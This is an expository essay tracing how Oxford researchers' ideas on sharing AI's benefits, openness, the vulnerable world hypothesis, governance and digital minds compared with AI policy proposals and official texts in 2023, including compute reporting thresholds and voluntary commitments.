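The same reasoning gives competitors a selfish motive to share. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from the chapter. Suppose a person's utility, or satisfaction, rises with the natural logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount. Set present wealth at 1, which has a utility of 0, and let the prize be 10¹² times as large. The person can have a tenth of the prize for certain or a one-in-ten chance of all of it:

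- A certain tenth is worth ln(10¹¹) ≈ 25.3.
- A one-in-ten chance of the whole is worth 0.1 × ln(10¹²) ≈ 2.8.

Both options have the same expected payout, but the certain share is worth about nine times as much to this person. The gamble is worth no more to them than a guaranteed 16 times their present wealth, which is a tiny fraction of the prize. If the prize were only ten times present wealth, the share would be worth about 0.69 and the gamble about 0.24, so the advantage of sharing grows with the prize.

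The result depends on the assumption that value grows with the logarithm of resources. Somebody who wants to create as many happy lives as possible may value ten times the resources ten times as much, and would then be indifferent between the two options. The chapter estimates that the reachable universe could support something like 10³⁵ human lives, so such a person would not run out of uses for the resources. A government that mainly wants to be stronger than its rival doesn't fit the assumption either, because it cares about its share rather than the total. Bostrom and colleagues limited epsilon-magnanimity to values that a modest amount of resources can satisfy, but the people racing to build superintelligence may not hold such values.

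### Should AI developers publish their work?

A company could also share AI by giving away the technology. OpenAI made openness part of its identity when it started in 2015, and its co-founder Elon Musk argued that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, released as an FHI technical report in 2016 and published as an article in 2017, examined whether this was wise.

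In the short term, openness spreads existing techniques at almost no cost, because one person's use of a program doesn't prevent another's. Over a somewhat longer period, companies may invest less in research if they cannot profit from secrets and patents. But openness saves researchers from duplicating each other's work, and the best young researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom thought that one laboratory choosing to be more open would probably speed up progress, but that the effect of forcing every laboratory to be open was unclear. He expected faster progress to be good on balance in these years, citing among other things the 1.2 million people who died on the roads each year.

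The long-term case depends on two problems: how to build an AI that does what its designers intend (the control problem), and how to ensure that whoever controls it uses it for the common good (the political problem). Openness makes the control problem harder because it shrinks the front-runner's lead, and FHI's race model had already suggested that close races are dangerous. In his slides *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom guessed that the leader might be a couple of years ahead if developers were secretive and a few months ahead if they were very open. The article gives a hypothetical example of safety work that takes six months and can start only once the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a two-year lead could do that work and stay in front, but one with a three-month lead would have to skip it or lose the race to someone less careful.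 The same applies to a safety method that makes the AI a hundred times slower.

On the political problem, openness has a real attraction, since it makes it less likely that one developer will keep all the benefits. Even here Bostrom found a complication. Suppose a developer needs k key ideas, and each researcher finds a given idea at a rate of r per year. Over y years, a lone researcher has each idea with probability p, and a group of n people has it with probability q:

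- p = 1 − e^(−ry)
- q = 1 − e^(−rny)

If one person has probability p of finding each idea a project needs, and a group has probability q, the group is (q/p)^k times as likely to find all k ideas. When one person has about a 9.5% chance of finding each idea, a group of ten is about 6.6 times as likely as that person to find a single idea, but about 290 times as likely to find three. Secrecy favours big organisations, because each organisation must find every idea for itself. If everyone publishes and the winner only has to add the last idea, a small group has a much better chance. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, but it shows why open research could end with an obscure team in control.

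He also doubted Musk's hope that many AIs would keep each other in check. Competition among many humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet, and AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw.

The short-term and long-term answers differ partly because they benefit different people. Almost 1% of the population dies each year, so anyone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want superintelligence soon. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding extinction than about a few years' delay. Much of the disagreement over open research is about how much weight to give future generations, and further study of software can't settle that question.

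Bostrom's advice depended on what a developer might publish. He thought developers should share their safety methods and, generally, their values, goals and governance arrangements. Publishing capabilities would help society prepare but might intensify the race. Publishing science and code made more sense early than late, and the slides recommend "openness for now", followed by pooled research among trusted groups that could withhold dangerous findings. As Bostrom pointed out, this plan is flawed because a developer who can stop sharing at any time has not made a credible promise to share.

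The article's proposals would be much easier to turn into policy than the chapter's. An official could draft a requirement to publish safety methods and plans, although Bostrom mostly addressed developers. He also suggested that rival laboratories own shares in each other and that a neutral third party monitor their progress. His advice to become less open later gives only a general direction, because he didn't say how to tell when that time had come.

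### The urn of inventions

The slides also contained an early version of an argument that Bostrom later applied to technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

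His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but nobody knew this before physicists did the research. If bombs had been that easy to make, governments might have tried to close physics departments or confiscate glass, but people would still have learned the method.

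The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts: states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

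Bostrom distinguished four kinds of vulnerability:

- **Type 1:** mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can devastate civilisation, as with the home-made nuclear bomb.
- **Type 2a:** powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to cause mass destruction. This could have happened in the Cold War if whichever side struck first had been able to destroy all the other's missiles.
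- **Type 2b:** very many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the total is devastating. Global warming would be an example if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide.
- **Type 0:** a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who believe that its benefits outweigh its costs destroy civilisation by accident. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked one of the reactions.

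In the paper, AI is one of several technologies that might produce a Type 2a vulnerability, along with biological weapons and swarms of killer drones.

Bostrom considered four ways out. Stopping all technological development would be nearly impossible and itself a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would not help much against Type 1. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if it were easy, which is at least 8,000 people worldwide. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new weapon. If that number could be anything from one upwards, with each factor of ten equally likely, halving the 8,000 would reduce the risk by ln 2 ÷ ln 8,000, or about 8%. Bostrom's own estimate was 5% to 10%.

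The remaining options are preventive policing, to stop individuals, and global governance, to stop states. Some dangers would require both, since one country that refused to police a lethal technology could endanger everyone else.

### The price of protection

In the paper's example of how the policing might work, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video to computers. When the software detects something suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can send the police. Bostrom calculated that if this cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output. For eight billion people and a world output of $120 trillion, the figure is 0.93%.

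Readers have often taken this as a recommendation. One commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a forum essay, objected that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a sufficiently dangerous technology exists. The commenter is right about the scenario but slightly understates Bostrom's position. He wrote that the hypothesis gives a reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, in rough proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He declined to judge whether that reason outweighed the reasons against.

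He also argued that waiting for a dangerous discovery before building a surveillance system might fail, because the system would take years to build and the discovery might leave only days to respond. International agreement takes even longer. Both superpowers recognised the threat of nuclear war for decades, yet they did not disarm enough to remove it.

The main objection is that such a system could make tyranny permanent. A government that sees everything can crush any opposition, and if a harmful ideology captured a world government, no other country would be left to show a better way. Bostrom accepted these points and proposed building the system in advance but leaving most of it switched off, with technical safeguards that required several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use it. He also suggested that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a worse system from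 being built in a panic.

Neither reply fully answers the objection. Safeguards last only as long as the institutions behind them, and a future tyrant could seize a standby system. A more serious problem is that a permanent world tyranny might itself count as an existential catastrophe, which Bostrom defines to include the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The remedy could then be as bad as the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, and the choice would depend on which is more likely. The paper estimates neither probability. Bostrom regarded the hypothesis as an open question, and thought only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

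The case for policing and global governance is therefore conditional and sets only a general direction. But the same paper contains some of the FHI proposals that would be easiest to write into law. Governments could require background checks for people who work in certain biology laboratories, license amateur experiments, and make suppliers verify their customers' identities. They could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a DNA synthesis machine. Bostrom recommended starting with partial measures like these, but they concern biology, and he offered no equivalent list for AI.

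Bostrom offered a general rule, differential technological development: slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. A research funder can apply it now, for example by funding disease monitoring and refusing to fund cheaper ways of enriching uranium. Applying it to AI is harder, because the same general method may serve both attack and defence.

### What would ideal governance look like?

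Dafoe devoted the third part of his 2018 research agenda to "AI ideal governance", the question of what institutions countries and companies would build if they could cooperate well enough. He wanted researchers to identify values that different groups share, design institutions to serve them, and describe the benefits in a simple and attractive way. An appealing goal might help rivals cooperate, since fighting over shares would put a vast gain for everyone at risk.

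Dafoe saw a tension between the principles of security and autonomy (freedom and national sovereignty). Security might require central control over AI development, or close surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down. He asked for the least intrusive arrangement that would still be safe, and for institutions that could resist both dictators and oppressive majorities.

Nearly all of this takes the form of questions, and Dafoe said it was the least developed part of his agenda and of the field. In one passage he went further, saying that it might already be possible to make collective commitments to redistribute future wealth, because people discount the future, value extra wealth less as they get richer, and do not know who will own the future wealth. The Windfall Clause is based on the same reasoning.

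His discussion of how to avoid an AI race is more concrete. It sets out four models for an international body, each stronger than the one before:

1. An agency sets safety standards, so that everyone knows what compliance means.
2. It also checks whether countries comply, and authorises sanctions against those that do not. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Trade Organization are the precedents.
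3. It has enough power to enforce the rules itself.
4. It controls the dangerous technology directly and has a monopoly on developing it, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

Dafoe called the first model feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. A diplomat could almost draft it now, starting from the founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already authorizes the agency to set safety standards. For the fourth model, Dafoe asked what could persuade the great powers to give up so much control, but did not claim to know the answer.

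Later researchers have filled in some of the detail. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours a joint international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Its author prefers this to regulated private companies because it might reduce racing, and to a project led by the United Nations because it seems more feasible. Worries about such a project include bureaucracy, abuse of power and the strangeness of the arrangement.

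### Bostrom's later answer

Bostrom (2025) moved in the opposite direction in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. He proposed leaving AGI to one or more companies, which people around the world could buy shares in and which would operate within a framework of rules set by a government. The model would also reduce the risk that a state seizes the companies, strengthen their corporate governance and add international agreements where these were desirable and feasible. FHI had closed by the time he published the proposal, so it falls outside the Oxford work, but it answers the question that Dafoe had posed.

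In a preamble for an online forum, Bostrom described the model as "basically the status quo", or at least something the status quo partly resembles, whereas an earlier paper had discussed world government. According to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, the model's main attraction is that it relies on property rights, which courts and markets have tested more thoroughly than any newly designed institution. Foreign governments could invest too, so a country without an AI company of its own would have something to lose if it sabotaged the leader. The openness article had already suggested that developers hold shares in each other, and the 2025 model extends that idea to everyone with money to invest.

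Open investment does less for people with no money to invest. The girl in Azerbaijan would get a share only if her family or her government bought one, so open investment on its own fails the test of universal benefit that Bostrom helped write. It also conflicts with Senator Sanders's plan to take half of each large AI company's stock, which is the kind of seizure the model is meant to prevent.

The 2025 paper's proposals are easier to draft as policy than anything Bostrom wrote about world order at FHI. A government could relax its limits on foreign shareholders, or promise compensation if it ever took over a company. Bostrom said he put the model forward because people needed a developed version to compare with the alternatives, not because he had great conviction in it.

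### Digital minds

Some of the beings who might claim shares and votes could be programs. Bostrom and colleagues used the term "mind crime" for computations that are wrong in themselves, such as running a program that can suffer and mistreating it. They thought people might do this without noticing, partly because officials are not used to considering the welfare of software. A digital mind may also have no face or voice to show distress, and it may be hard to tell what counts as mistreating a mind very unlike a human one. Digital minds are also easy to copy, so one careless decision could affect enormous numbers of them.

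Cheap copying would also disrupt ordinary politics. A program that doubled daily would outnumber humanity in 33 days. According to the chapter, if each copy had a vote, a democracy would have to choose between denying some people an equal vote, restricting the creation of new people, and letting the rich buy elections by paying for copies. A welfare state that supported every child would soon go bankrupt.

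The chapter's footnotes contain two possible rules. One would require anyone who wanted to create a new mind to first set aside enough money to support it. The other would divide a parent program's vote among its copies, so that no family of programs gained power by multiplying. Both are specific enough for a lawyer to draft, but a legislature would first have to decide which programs count as people, and the chapter gives no test for that.

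Bostrom and Shulman developed the subject further in their 2022 propositions on digital minds. Most of these are principles for a distant society and offer general directions, but a few concern the present. They proposed that developers store enough information about their most advanced systems to reconstruct them, in case someone later concluded that people had ignored those systems' interests. They also suggested that the largest AI organisations appoint somebody to represent the interests of digital minds. An official could draft either proposal as a requirement without first settling whether any existing program is conscious, because keeping a file or paying one employee costs little compared with the wrong it might allow people to correct.

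## What did the Oxford researchers ask governments and companies to do in 2023?

By 2023 the Oxford researchers had many ideas about distributing AI's benefits and about the long term, and governments were asking for advice on AI. GovAI's staff replied with detailed requests about testing, reporting and computing power. They did not ask for a profit-sharing scheme in their main published replies. One reply mentions redistributing AI profits as an aim but proposes no way to do it.

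Judging by the public evidence, GovAI did not ask governments for the Windfall Clause in 2023, so governments did not turn it down. Officials mostly encountered the ideas about superintelligence as reasons for safety rules.

### Fifty statements about AI laboratories

GovAI's fullest list of what companies should do comes from a survey it ran between 26 April and 8 May. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts and received 51 replies. They asked about "AGI labs", meaning OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and similar companies. Twenty-five of the respondents said they worked at one.

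The survey had 50 statements about what these labs should do, 20 of them optional. Respondents rated each from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the average rating was 1.39. Fifty of the 51 respondents, or 98%, agreed that labs should test their models for dangerous capabilities and assess the risks before releasing them. The same number wanted outside auditors, restrictions on the use of powerful models, and "red teams", people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The only statement without majority support was that labs should notify each other before releasing powerful models, and 42% agreed with it.

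None of the 50 statements is about sharing profits. The closest is that labs should notify the people a powerful model will harm before releasing it, but it does not include paying them.

Nobody asked the experts about profit sharing, so we can't conclude that they opposed it. Schuett and colleagues limited the survey to practices "intended to reduce risk". The Windfall Clause was mainly a way to share wealth, so it did not obviously qualify. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had made the statements easier to agree with. The experts might also have agreed with an equally abstract statement that labs should share extreme profits.

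The survey is also weak evidence of what experts in general think. The researchers who ran it admitted that they had probably favoured people they already knew, and no respondent said they worked in government.

### What the respondents thought was missing

Respondents could also suggest practices of their own, and they came up with another 50. Four of these are about the conflict between profit and the public good:

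- Labs should educate their staff and investors about safety measures that cost profit but benefit society.
- A lab's governance should allow it to give up profit for society's benefit.
- A lab should have an independent board with a mandate to put society above shareholders.
- Labs should protect themselves against lawsuits for giving up profit.

The last suggestion is close to the legal question O'Keefe studied for FHI in 2018. But all four suggestions are about how a lab makes decisions. A lab could follow all of them by delaying a risky product, without sharing its profits with anyone outside the company.

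Two respondents suggested a "merge and assist" clause, under which a company would promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI and to help it instead. As with the Windfall Clause, the company would make the promise in advance and might never have to keep it, but it would be promising to share the work and not necessarily the money.

A few suggestions concerned the more distant future. One respondent wanted labs to write down what they would do with an AGI if they built one, and another wanted them to keep the option of stopping if they could not build it safely. A third suggestion was to limit the harm AI systems might suffer if they turned out to be sentient or have moral status. Carl Shulman, who wrote about digital minds with Bostrom, was one of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, but the answers were anonymous, so nobody can tell whether this suggestion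 was his.

### The reply to the White House

The White House's science office gave GovAI's researchers a better opportunity when it asked for comments on national priorities for AI, a topic broad enough to include who should get the money. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) replied on 7 July with *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*. The reply gives the views of its four authors and, like GovAI's other 2023 replies, is not an official GovAI position.

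Its most concrete requests concern "compute", the computing power that companies need to train AI models. The table shows three of them next to the passage on profits.

| Subject | Who would have to act | What they would do | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Developers of frontier AI | Report any run above a certain size to the government | The size |
| Customer checks | Companies that sell computing power | Find out who is buying very large amounts | The size |
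| Export controls on chips | The US government | Give the agency that enforces them more money and better tools | How much money |
| Profits from AI | Nobody named | Redistribute them so that a few leading labs do not get everything | Who pays, how much, to whom and by what method |

Schuett and colleagues also explained how the government could begin. In a voluntary pilot, a few companies would tell it how much compute they were using and how their models had done in capability tests, before and during training. Shortly before release, the companies could let a government body use the model directly. The customer checks would resemble those banks must carry out. Sellers of computing power could start by looking for suspicious activity, such as unusually large transfers of data to China.

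Developers would also have to assess risks, let outside experts examine their models, follow shared guidelines on release, keep watching for new dangers afterwards and meet cybersecurity standards. The four authors thought the government might one day need to license frontier models, but they were unsure whether the next generation would justify it.

Near the end of the reply, in a section on AI and democracy, its four authors write that "democratising" AI partly means redistributing profits, so that the value does not "accrue only to a few leading AI labs", and that a range of people should have a say in how this is done. One of the four, Elizabeth Seger, was also the lead author of the March 2023 paper on democratising AI, which the reply cites in a footnote. An official who followed up the citation would have found the Windfall Clause, but the reply itself does not mention the clause,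 a tax or a public fund.

The requests about compute have gaps too, since none of them gives a number. But an official could pick a threshold for training runs after a few meetings with engineers, and the reporting duty is almost specific enough for a lawyer to draft. The sentence about profits gives only a general direction, like much of Bostrom's work on superintelligence, so the official would have to design the whole policy.

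### What happened to the longer-term ideas?

The reply to the White House does not ask the government to prepare for superintelligence itself. One reason it gives for regulating the next generation of models is that some people think certain combinations of AI capabilities could lead to human extinction.

But the reply's reasons for governing compute include one of Bostrom's general rules, differential technological development. A government that influences who gets computing power can steer it towards more beneficial systems. This gave officials a practical way to apply the rule to AI, but no test for which systems are more beneficial.

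In the reply, Schuett and colleagues also warned against assuming that developers should publish their most capable models for anyone to download. Their reason was that people with the right training could remove a model's safety restrictions and the developer could not take the model back. This concern was more immediate than Bostrom's, which was partly that openness could intensify a race.

They wanted the rules to get stricter as models used more compute, which fits Dafoe's idea of scalable governance. Similarly, the survey proposes that labs secure their models in proportion to what the models can do, and eventually at least as well as an intelligence agency would. An official could support both measures without believing that superintelligence is coming.

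### The other replies to governments

A month before the White House reply, GovAI researchers answered a request from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, for advice on holding AI companies accountable. Thornton, Schuett and colleagues (2023) concentrated on audits in *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*. They wanted the government to immediately support standards and a secure channel for outside researchers to study models and, soon afterwards, to require independent audits before and after release. They also wanted the government to have the power to block the release of a sufficiently harmful model or pause its training.

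Thornton and colleagues told the agency that 98% of AI governance experts supported outside audits, citing the May survey. The percentage is accurate, but it came from 50 people in a small profession and sounds like the view of a much larger group.

The researchers did not mention profits to the agency, but this means little because the agency had asked about accountability. The lack of a profit-sharing request in their response to the White House is more significant, because the White House had asked a much wider question.

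In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023) complained that the review, a study of Britain's needs for computing power, barely covered dangerous uses. The five signatories came from several organisations, with two from GovAI and one from OpenAI. They asked the government to look into customer checks and the reporting of very large training runs, both of which GovAI researchers later proposed to the White House. They also suggested extra conditions for anyone who wanted a lot of publicly funded compute.

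Whittlestone and colleagues' fourth suggestion was that a planned national research service should give academics access to private companies' most advanced models. This is the closest any of these replies comes to a detailed distributive request, and it would narrow the gap in resources between universities and companies. But Whittlestone and colleagues mainly wanted academics to be able to check the models, and the public would benefit only indirectly.

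The reporting idea became more detailed in a post on GovAI's blog. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, described a voluntary pilot run by the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. Companies would report:

- what they intended a new model to do
- which tests they had run on it, and the results
- how much computing they had used, and how long training took
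- which chips they had used, how many, and where

Ideally, the first report would arrive at least a month before training began, and another at least a month before release. A policy manager and two technical experts could run the programme. Mulani and Whittlestone foresaw that a company might avoid tests that could reveal embarrassing risks, so they suggested that the government promise to limit how it used the results. They interviewed government and lab staff before writing the proposal, and they offered GovAI's help in finding people to work on it.

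The Windfall Clause had been just as specific about rates and thresholds, but nobody had written an equivalent plan for a ministry, with a host institution for the scheme and a staff of three.

It is less clear whether GovAI responded to the British government's March white paper, the main British consultation of the year. GovAI is not among the 207 people and organisations that the government later listed as having replied through its online survey. It may have replied by email, since the government did not name those who did.

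The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank where Jess Whittlestone worked, did reply. CLTR's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, Britain's science ministry, lists economic displacement among the risks from AI, but none of its three detailed recommendations would help a person who had lost a job to AI. The recommendations are for standards for the most general models, the information-sharing pilot, and good practice in the government's own monitoring of risk.

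### Muehlhauser's list and the Rethink Priorities survey

The people who funded this work had similar priorities. Luke Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board. Many people were asking him for policy ideas in April 2023, and *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) lists his personal guesses about what would reduce existential risk from AI.

Several of the 12 ideas went further than GovAI's replies. Muehlhauser wanted companies to need a licence to develop a frontier model, and another to assemble a large cluster of advanced chips. He also proposed limits on exporting frontier models, security features built into chips, and a way to shut down large computing clusters in an emergency. His other ideas included independent testing, accident reporting, and government funding for safety and security research. He warned that, as far as he knew, nobody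 had worked out any of the 12 in enough detail for immediate use.

None of these proposals would share profits. The closest is clearer legal liability, which would make AI developers pay for the concrete harm they caused. It would compensate accident victims but give nothing to people who had simply missed out on the gains. Muehlhauser also wanted a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could work together on safety and security. Competition law was also a possible obstacle to a joint Windfall Clause, but a pact to give away profits would probably not have qualified for his exemption.

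Muehlhauser also named some policies that he had left out on purpose, including new global institutions for regulating AI. He thought the world needed global regulation, but he had not yet seen a proposal that he expected to be both feasible and effective. He preferred that the United States act first and then persuade other countries to follow. This is the closest thing in these documents to a considered refusal of a long-horizon idea, and it came from a funder rather than a government. Profit sharing is not on his list of deliberate omissions either, although he did not claim that the list was complete.

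Open Philanthropy had also paid for a broader survey of the field, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which went to 229 people in October and November 2022. The 107 who replied gave their views on funding each of 53 possible goals and described their overall plan for getting through the arrival of very powerful AI. They also estimated when such AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe.

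Rethink Priorities set conditions on sharing the results, and its public announcement does not list the 53 goals but defines them as goals for reducing extreme risk from AI. A scheme like the Windfall Clause could have fitted that definition as a way to slow an AI race, but hardly as a way to make the world fairer.

Other groups did make distributive requests. The Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, recommended that the government review how AGI might affect work, publish a white paper on what a universal basic income or a negative income tax might look like in the worst case, and run trials of both. A negative income tax pays people whose earnings fall below a set level. The recommendation was modest and did not draw on AI companies' profits, but a minister could have acted on it immediately.

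### What the authors of the Windfall Clause were doing

Six people wrote the 2020 report, and they were the most likely to press for the clause. By 2023 at least four of them were contributing to safety work.

| Author | By 2023 |
|---|---|
| Cullen O'Keefe | One of the lead authors of *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 proposal for safety rules |
| Jade Leung | Another of its lead authors |
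| Ben Garfinkel | Head of GovAI and co-author of the May survey |
| Allan Dafoe | At Google DeepMind, and a respondent to the survey |
| Peter Cihon | Co-author of a 2021 paper on corporate governance of AI, which Thornton and colleagues cited, but not a named contributor to the 2023 documents |
| Carrick Flynn | Not a named contributor to the 2023 documents |

The major proposal for governments that two of the six helped write was about safety rules. They had not necessarily given up on the clause. O'Keefe had published Jan Leike's criticism of it only the year before, and a person can support both safety tests and profit sharing.

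### Could they have asked in private?

Researchers also give advice that they do not publish. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's head of policy, had been seconded to the UK Cabinet Office, and Jonas Schuett had advised the British government on AI regulation before joining GovAI. When Anderljung and Lennart Heim commented on American export controls for chips, they kept a confidential version of their comments that people could request. Anton Korinek gave evidence to the Senate forum on AI and jobs, where he could naturally have discussed who gains from automation. Any of these researchers could have described the Windfall Clause to an official without leaving a public record.

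It still seems unlikely that the researchers campaigned seriously for profit sharing in private. The clause was not secret, and if they had been urging it on officials in meetings, they would have had little reason to leave it out of a public letter about national priorities. A passing mention is much more plausible, especially since the White House reply also contains one.

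## How much of this reached the official texts of 2023?

In the main official texts of 2023, officials never asked an AI company to share its profits. In most of them they promised that everyone would benefit from AI, and in a few they directed money or computing power to particular groups, but never out of a company's windfall. The worry about machines beyond human control had more influence on policy. Officials wrote about it from March onwards, and President Biden's order created a legal duty that addressed part of it.

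### The safety rule that went furthest

Reporting of large training runs is a useful comparison, because GovAI asked for it and a government made it compulsory. In its March white paper, the UK government suggested monitoring how much computing power developers used to train large language models, perhaps with a legal duty to report models over a certain size. It asked for public comment but called specific rules for such models premature. The white paper came out more than three months before GovAI's researchers proposed the idea to the White House, so they can't take all the credit.

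Biden's order of 30 October turned the idea into a duty. The text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were building, or meant to build, the most powerful models. Besides their training plans and test results, they had to describe how they protected the model from thieves. GovAI's reply had left the size of a reportable training run open. The order set provisional thresholds:

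- 10²⁶ operations to train a general model
- 10²³ operations to train a model mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA
- 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster, which its owner had to report even if it was idle

A cluster of that size running at its theoretical maximum would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the general threshold.

Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that GPT-4 took roughly a fifth of 10²⁶ operations to train. So the best-known model of the day had not reached the general threshold or the Windfall Clause's, but developers expected to pass the general one within a year or two.

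The order included a narrower version of the customer checks GovAI had requested. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, and to make their foreign resellers verify who was buying. The rules would exempt American customers, and their stated purpose was to counter cyberattacks.

In December, European Union negotiators settled on a lower figure, 10²⁵ operations. The AI Act would presume that a model above this figure posed "systemic risk", and its developer would have to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any risks found and report serious incidents.

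### Promises that everyone will benefit

In the last of their eight commitments to the White House in July, the seven companies promised to build frontier AI that would help with problems such as climate change and cancer. They also agreed to support training for students and workers so that they could "prosper from the benefits of AI". The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets no sum or deadline for this commitment. It resembles the AI for Good Fund, one of the three distributors in the 2020 report, but it would let a company charge full price for the products it develops, such as a cancer test.

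The voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made in public were probably the Windfall Clause's best chance of adoption in 2023, because the published terms allowed each company to promise more than they required. None is known to have offered a share of its profits.

The G7 governments reused much of the American list in October. In Action 9 of the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, they ask developers to prioritize AI for the climate, health and education, in support of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. They also repeat the point about training students and workers. The code makes clear who should act, but it is voluntary. The G7 leaders' statement in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2023) calls for "inclusive governance", which concerns who takes part in decisions, not who gets the money.

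Poorer countries had more of a voice at Bletchley. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the 28 countries that joined the European Union in the declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) calls for AI to serve everyone "in an inclusive manner in our countries and globally", and mentions the digital divide and the development gap. But the signatories only "welcomed" policies that could help developing countries build their own AI capacity, which didn't oblige anyone to act. Both items on the declaration's agenda for further work on frontier AI concern risk.

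The summit's agreement on testing involved a smaller group. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten companies, ten rich countries and the European Union.

The most detailed language on sharing came from the United Nations in December, when the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, a panel of outside experts, published an interim report called *Governing AI for Humanity*. Its first principle was that the world should govern AI inclusively, for the benefit of all. It also listed jobs that an international institution should do, including cooperation on training people, providing access to computing power, and sharing data sets and open models. This list comes close to naming a transfer, since it identifies what countries without an AI industry lack. But the panel had decided to discuss functions before institutions, so it did not specify who would provide the computing power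 or pay for it. As an adviser, it also had no power to commit governments.

All these texts assume that people will gain from AI by using it or learning to work with it, not by receiving a share of the money.

### Workers and competition

The American order's section on workers is the best evidence that governments did not simply forget about distribution. Biden gave the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers 180 days to report on AI's effects on the labour market, and the Secretary of Labor the same time to report on how well federal agencies could support people who lost their jobs to AI. The second report had to consider existing programmes such as unemployment insurance and "identify options, including potential legislative measures", for doing more.

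O'Keefe and colleagues had wanted the windfall to pay for "unemployability insurance", which this measure loosely resembles. It only just meets the test for a distributive proposal, by naming a type of payment, a payer (the public programmes) and a recipient (displaced workers). But it required only a report, and any money would have come from the programmes' usual funding, not from AI companies in particular.

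The rest of the section is weaker. The Labor Department had to publish good practice for employers on job losses, pay and staff monitoring, and other agencies then had to "consider" encouraging employers to follow it. The department also had to remind employers that existing law required them to pay people for all their hours when AI monitors the work.

British ministers said less about jobs. The foreword to the white paper mentions the fear that AI will displace workers and responds by describing how AI could free teachers and police officers from paperwork. Ministers also excluded some distributive questions from their plan, including access to computing power and how to balance the rights of AI developers against those of the people whose work they use to train models.

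The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, has a short passage on jobs. It lists computing, finance and law among the most exposed fields, and adds that new kinds of work may roughly make up for the work lost. The paper was not government policy, according to its disclaimer.

Its account of market power is closer to the Oxford work. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few companies can try, and a company that gets ahead may stay ahead, because it collects more data from its users and can use its own AI to speed up its research. O'Keefe and colleagues feared much the same thing. But the harms in the British paper are weaker competition, less choice for consumers and damage to democratic norms, with no mention of who gets the profits.

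Biden tried to limit market power by promoting competition. He told agencies to address "concentrated control of key inputs", such as chips and data, and encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its powers. He also directed help to small firms, though some of it was tiny. The Small Business Administration, for example, was to set aside up to $2 million in bonus prizes for business accelerators that offered AI training and other support. If this policy worked, there would be fewer giant profits to share, but O'Keefe and colleagues had doubted that American competition law could achieve this.

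### Who actually received something?

Three measures did move resources to somebody, or would at least help somebody to claim them.

The largest was computing power for researchers. Biden gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to start a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which would lend computers, data and models to American researchers. Officials were to seek resources from private companies as well as government, and Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the contributors when the pilot opened in January 2024. Britain had already announced £900 million for a supercomputer and its own research resource. These schemes share the means to build AI, but with scientists at home, who are not the intended beneficiaries of the Windfall Clause.

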